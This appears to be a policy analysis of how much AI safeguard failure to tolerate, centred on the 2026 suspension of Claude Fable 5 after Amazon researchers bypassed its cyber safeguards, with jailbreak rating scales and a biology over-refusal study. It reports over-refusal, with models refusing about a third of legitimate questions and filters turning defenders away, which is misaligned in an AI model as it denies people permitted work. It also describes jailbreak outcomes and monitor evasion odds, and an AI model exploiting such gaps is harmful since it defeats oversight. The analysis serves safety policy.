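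Suppose a monitor detects only 2% of the harmful answers that the filters miss. An attacker who needs 100 answers would have about a 13% chance of collecting them all undetected, if the chance of detection were independent for each answer. But if the monitor reviews only requests that the filters have flagged, it will detect none of the answers they miss. The developer has to monitor some unflagged traffic as well to gain the extra protection.

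Bans make the search for a jailbreak harder. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the 198,000 queries against the final system must have included at least 9,900 refusals. If the developer had banned every account after ten refusals, the same search would have used up nearly 1,000 accounts. But an attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else may never trigger a refusal, and so may keep the account.

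Strict bans would also affect some legitimate users. If false refusals were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal, and ten would be extremely unlikely. But Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals were more common on chemistry questions, so a chemist could reach the limit while most customers never had a request refused.

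Patching does not make the first successful attack less likely, but it limits how long others can use the same method. Sharma and colleagues recommend both rapid patching and monitoring as complements to their filters, but did not test either. In preliminary experiments, they trained the model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned from ordinary text did not reliably carry over to computer code, and filters were easier to update. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after each round of repairs, which also suggests that patches work mainly against known attacks.

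Bans and patches help more the longer the attacker still has to work. Someone who needs months of answers from the model can lose access halfway through, but they keep the answers they already have.

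## How much safeguard failure to tolerate, and who decides

Since no combination of safeguard layers stops every attack, someone has to decide which failures are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. The US government and Anthropic had no agreed limit on failures when they disagreed about this in the case of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

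### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges that AISI uses to measure hacking ability.

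Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The finding reached the White House, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

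On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

Accounts of the talks before the order differ. Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to newspaper reports summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

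### What each side would tolerate

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government makes its own assessments, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Neither the letter nor his reported testimony included a probability or a level of harm. Financial Express reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this with the company.

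The government had a reasonable case for acting before the evidence was complete. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos-level hacking ability, and Amazon, a credible company, had got past them within days of release. Amazon's demonstration used simple, known flaws, so it could not show whether the same approach would work on difficult ones. An official who thought it might would treat even one unexplained bypass as intolerable. However, the order addressed only part of that risk, because it would have let any American keep using a model with a known hole in its safeguards. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that goods reach people not supposed to have them.

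According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted some safeguard failures in advance. The company expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which give limited help in specific circumstances, and thought somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to detect successful attacks quickly, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. It considered the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market, which is a judgement about marginal risk. Anthropic also argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, leading developers could release almost nothing new.

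Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, which supports this claim, but that does not make any particular amount of failure acceptable. Aviation regulators limit how often a valve may stick, even though nobody can make one that never does.

Anthropic's better argument was that weaker models gave the same help. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models tested on the one exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The tests also show only that Amazon's researchers gained little, and a more ambitious attacker might have gained more. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an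 analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI had already developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count that jailbreak as universal.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and denied that the safeguards had failed. She wrote that defenders need a model that can repair faulty code and test the repair, and Kahn quotes her conclusion: "That is not a guardrail bypass." She thought any attempt to block the behaviour would only weaken the model for defence. The failure to avoid, in her view, is a "trigger-happy" safeguard that turns defenders away while the bugs remain in their software. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls. They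 argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at these tasks. The signatories know the work well, but many would also lose a useful tool if the restrictions stayed.

### The filter that ended the dispute

The figure of over 99% applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence about attackers who try something else. Even with that technique, someone who kept trying could get something through. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to tell which standard they failed to meet.

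Anthropic introduced the new filter to stop a bypass it considered minor. It acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement gives no figure. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and classes debugging and the repair of simple flaws as benign. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

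Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. For simple flaws like those in Amazon's report, the filter may therefore switch the user to another model more often than it keeps the user from getting help. The filter would matter more for difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find, if the technique worked on those.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

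Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, and it published a draft scale in July. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Raters give each jailbreak a score from zero to three on four dimensions, as Tom's Hardware describes:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
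|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

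The first two dimensions make up severity, and the other two make up likelihood. Adding the scores gives a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the others can change it. If that score is zero, developers should handle the problem through their ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum has invited public comments until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

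On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score zero for capability gain, so its ease of use would hardly matter. An official who believed it also worked on difficult flaws might give it a two or a three. Using the scale would have shown that testing the bypass on flaws weaker models cannot find could settle the dispute. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run such tests whenever somebody reports a jailbreak. Its own proposed scale includes "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for only a single exchange or throughout a long automated task. The Forum's framework has no separate score for depth.

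Aviation's severity classes also sort failures by their consequences, but the FAA sets a maximum frequency for each class from minor upwards, and engineers have to design the airplane to stay within those limits. The Forum's raters assess a jailbreak after somebody has found it, and developers can use the rating to decide what to fix first. The framework sets no limit on the number of critical jailbreaks a year, so a developer could apply it faithfully and still have fifty.

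The two scales also use different baselines. A crash that kills two people counts as catastrophic regardless of how many other airplanes crash, whereas the capability gain from a jailbreak shrinks as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this for its draft scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. In 2021, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks against current tools makes sense for ranking repairs, but as a measure of safety it has the same rising baseline as marginal risk.

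A limit could be based on how aviation engineers assess hidden failures, which is to multiply how often a part fails by how long the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose people find four critical jailbreaks a year in a model, and each works for three days before the developer fixes it. The model is then open to serious misuse for 12 days, or 3.3% of the year. The FAA's cap of 1 in 1,000 for certain hidden failures would allow less than nine hours a year, or about two hours per jailbreak. Anthropic promises to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Both measures should shorten the exposure, but neither sets a maximum, and the calculation cannot include jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

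### What a stricter filter is worth

Whether a stricter filter is worth its extra false refusals depends on what both kinds of failure cost. In the following invented case, a new filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of a billion daily requests, and each false refusal costs the user 10 cents:

1 billion × 0.3% × $0.10 × 365 days = about $110 million a year

If the filter makes a $110 billion disaster less likely, it pays for itself once it cuts the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points:

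$110 million ÷ $110 billion = 0.001

A fall from 1% to 0.9% a year would be just enough to justify the filter, but a fall to 0.95% would not. Under the British ALARP rule, the developer would have to accept costs somewhat above the benefit. If the developer applied a factor of ten, the highest suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

Nobody has measured any of the quantities that determine the answer. Ten cents is roughly what 20 seconds of a person's time is worth at $18 an hour, so it is a reasonable figure if the user just rewords the request. At that rate, a programmer who loses half an hour loses $9, and a hospital that leaves a flaw unrepaired could lose far more. Estimates of the disaster's cost could easily differ by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows how much the filter would have to reduce the yearly chance of disaster,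 in percentage points, to cover its cost.

| Cost of each false refusal | $11 billion disaster | $110 billion disaster | $1.1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 cents | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The smallest and largest results differ by a factor of 10,000. The developer also has to know how much the filter reduces the chance of disaster, which it can only estimate with a risk model.

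The risk model would have to account for attackers who switch to a less protected AI model, since safeguards are much stronger at some developers than at others. If three quarters of attackers could switch without losing much, a filter that seemed to cut the risk by 0.1 points would cut it by only 0.025.

Moussouris's objection affects the same number. Suppose the filter prevents attacks that would have added 0.15 points to the yearly chance of disaster, but it also turns away defenders, who then leave unrepaired flaws that add 0.08 points. The net reduction is 0.07 points, which is no longer enough to justify the filter. If the unrepaired flaws added 0.2 points, the filter would make a disaster more likely, and it would not be worth having even if refusals had no other drawbacks.

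### A limit on false refusals in biology

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026), a study of biology assistants, started from the other side of the trade-off, with a limit on false refusals. It tested combinations of a language model and an added filter. To pass, a combination had to interfere with no more than 20% of legitimate questions, whether by refusing, removing part of the answer or attaching a warning. The limit applied to the upper end of the statistical range, so a measured rate just below 20% would not be enough. The combination also had to interfere more often with dangerous questions than with similar harmless ones.

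Some models exceeded the 20% limit even without an added filter. On one set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. An added filter cannot reverse a model's refusal, so no filter setting could have brought either Claude model below the limit.

In the next stage, two of six combinations passed, both built on the older Claude Opus 4.5. One interfered with 3.7% of routine laboratory questions and the other with 0%. Mahato then tried them on 104 new pairs of questions, each with one harmless question and one the model was supposed to refuse.

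| | Harmless questions affected | Harmful questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 31 of 104 | 92 of 104 |
| With a Gemini model as the filter | 42 of 104 | 92 of 104 |
| With a filter based on wording and format | 31 of 104 | 95 of 104 |

Both combinations failed the 20% limit by a wide margin, and almost all their protection came from the model's own refusals. The Gemini filter caught no more harmful questions and interfered with eleven more harmless ones. Some of those eleven may be technical faults, because Mahato counted malformed output against the filter. The simpler filter caught three more harmful questions without affecting any more harmless ones.

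The combinations barely affected routine questions but interfered with 30 to 40% of harmless questions in the matched pairs. An average such as the 0.3% in the invented cost test can therefore hide a heavy burden on a few people. Most customers might never notice a filter that regularly stops a virologist from working, and pricing every refusal at 10 cents would miss most of the virologist's loss.

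Mahato's study did not measure any reduction in biological risk, so its results cannot show whether the safeguards were worth this burden. None of the automated judges that scored several aspects of an answer at once was reliable enough to determine what dangerous information remained after a filter had edited the answer. The 104 pairs came from a single public dataset, and no independent experts had confirmed its labels. The limit was also a choice, and at 10% none of the six second-stage combinations would have passed.

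### Who sets the limit

The invented filter costs society $110 million a year and saves about as much. Suppose the developer would have to pay only $5 billion of the damage from a disaster, because it would go bankrupt or because victims could not prove that its model had helped. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth only $5 million to the developer. It does not bear the full cost of false refusals either, so it has no particular reason to choose the filter that is best for everybody and could choose one that is too weak or too strict.

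In aviation and nuclear power, a public regulator decides how much failure to tolerate and publishes its reasons. The FAA had to respond when Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator objected to its treatment of single failures. In AI, the decision belongs mostly to the developer. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that each member company has published its own framework for severe risks. Yet the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". Anyone can comment on the Forum's rating framework, but it covers only how to score a jailbreak, and the public has no comparable chance to say how much risk it will accept.

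The government issued the order against Fable 5 without the kind of process that the FAA follows. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that it is legally unsettled whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

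Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. If there had been a published limit, both men could have checked the order against it. Kessler expects more rules on releases but doubts that more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to an executive order from June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

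Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its statement proposes no limit on failures for that process to apply.

The people with the most to lose from a safeguard failure had little part in the dispute over Fable 5, which mainly involved its developer, a cloud company that also sells access to Anthropic's models, American officials and security professionals. A cyberattack on a hospital or a water company harms patients and households, many of them outside the United States, who may never have used an AI model. Starr's work on imposed risks suggests that these people might want a much stricter limit on safeguard failures than the model's users. They might also care more about false refusals than a developer would expect, if those refusals left their local hospital's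 software unrepaired.

One objection to public limits is that rule-making takes years, whereas a serious jailbreak may need a response within hours. Aviation regulators set limits and respond to urgent faults through separate processes. The one-in-a-billion figure has hardly changed since regulators derived it from the Concorde rules, but the FAA can issue an emergency order about a particular fault within days. The standing process that CNAS proposes would cover urgent decisions about individual jailbreaks. A public body would still have to set the limit beforehand, and the NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals.
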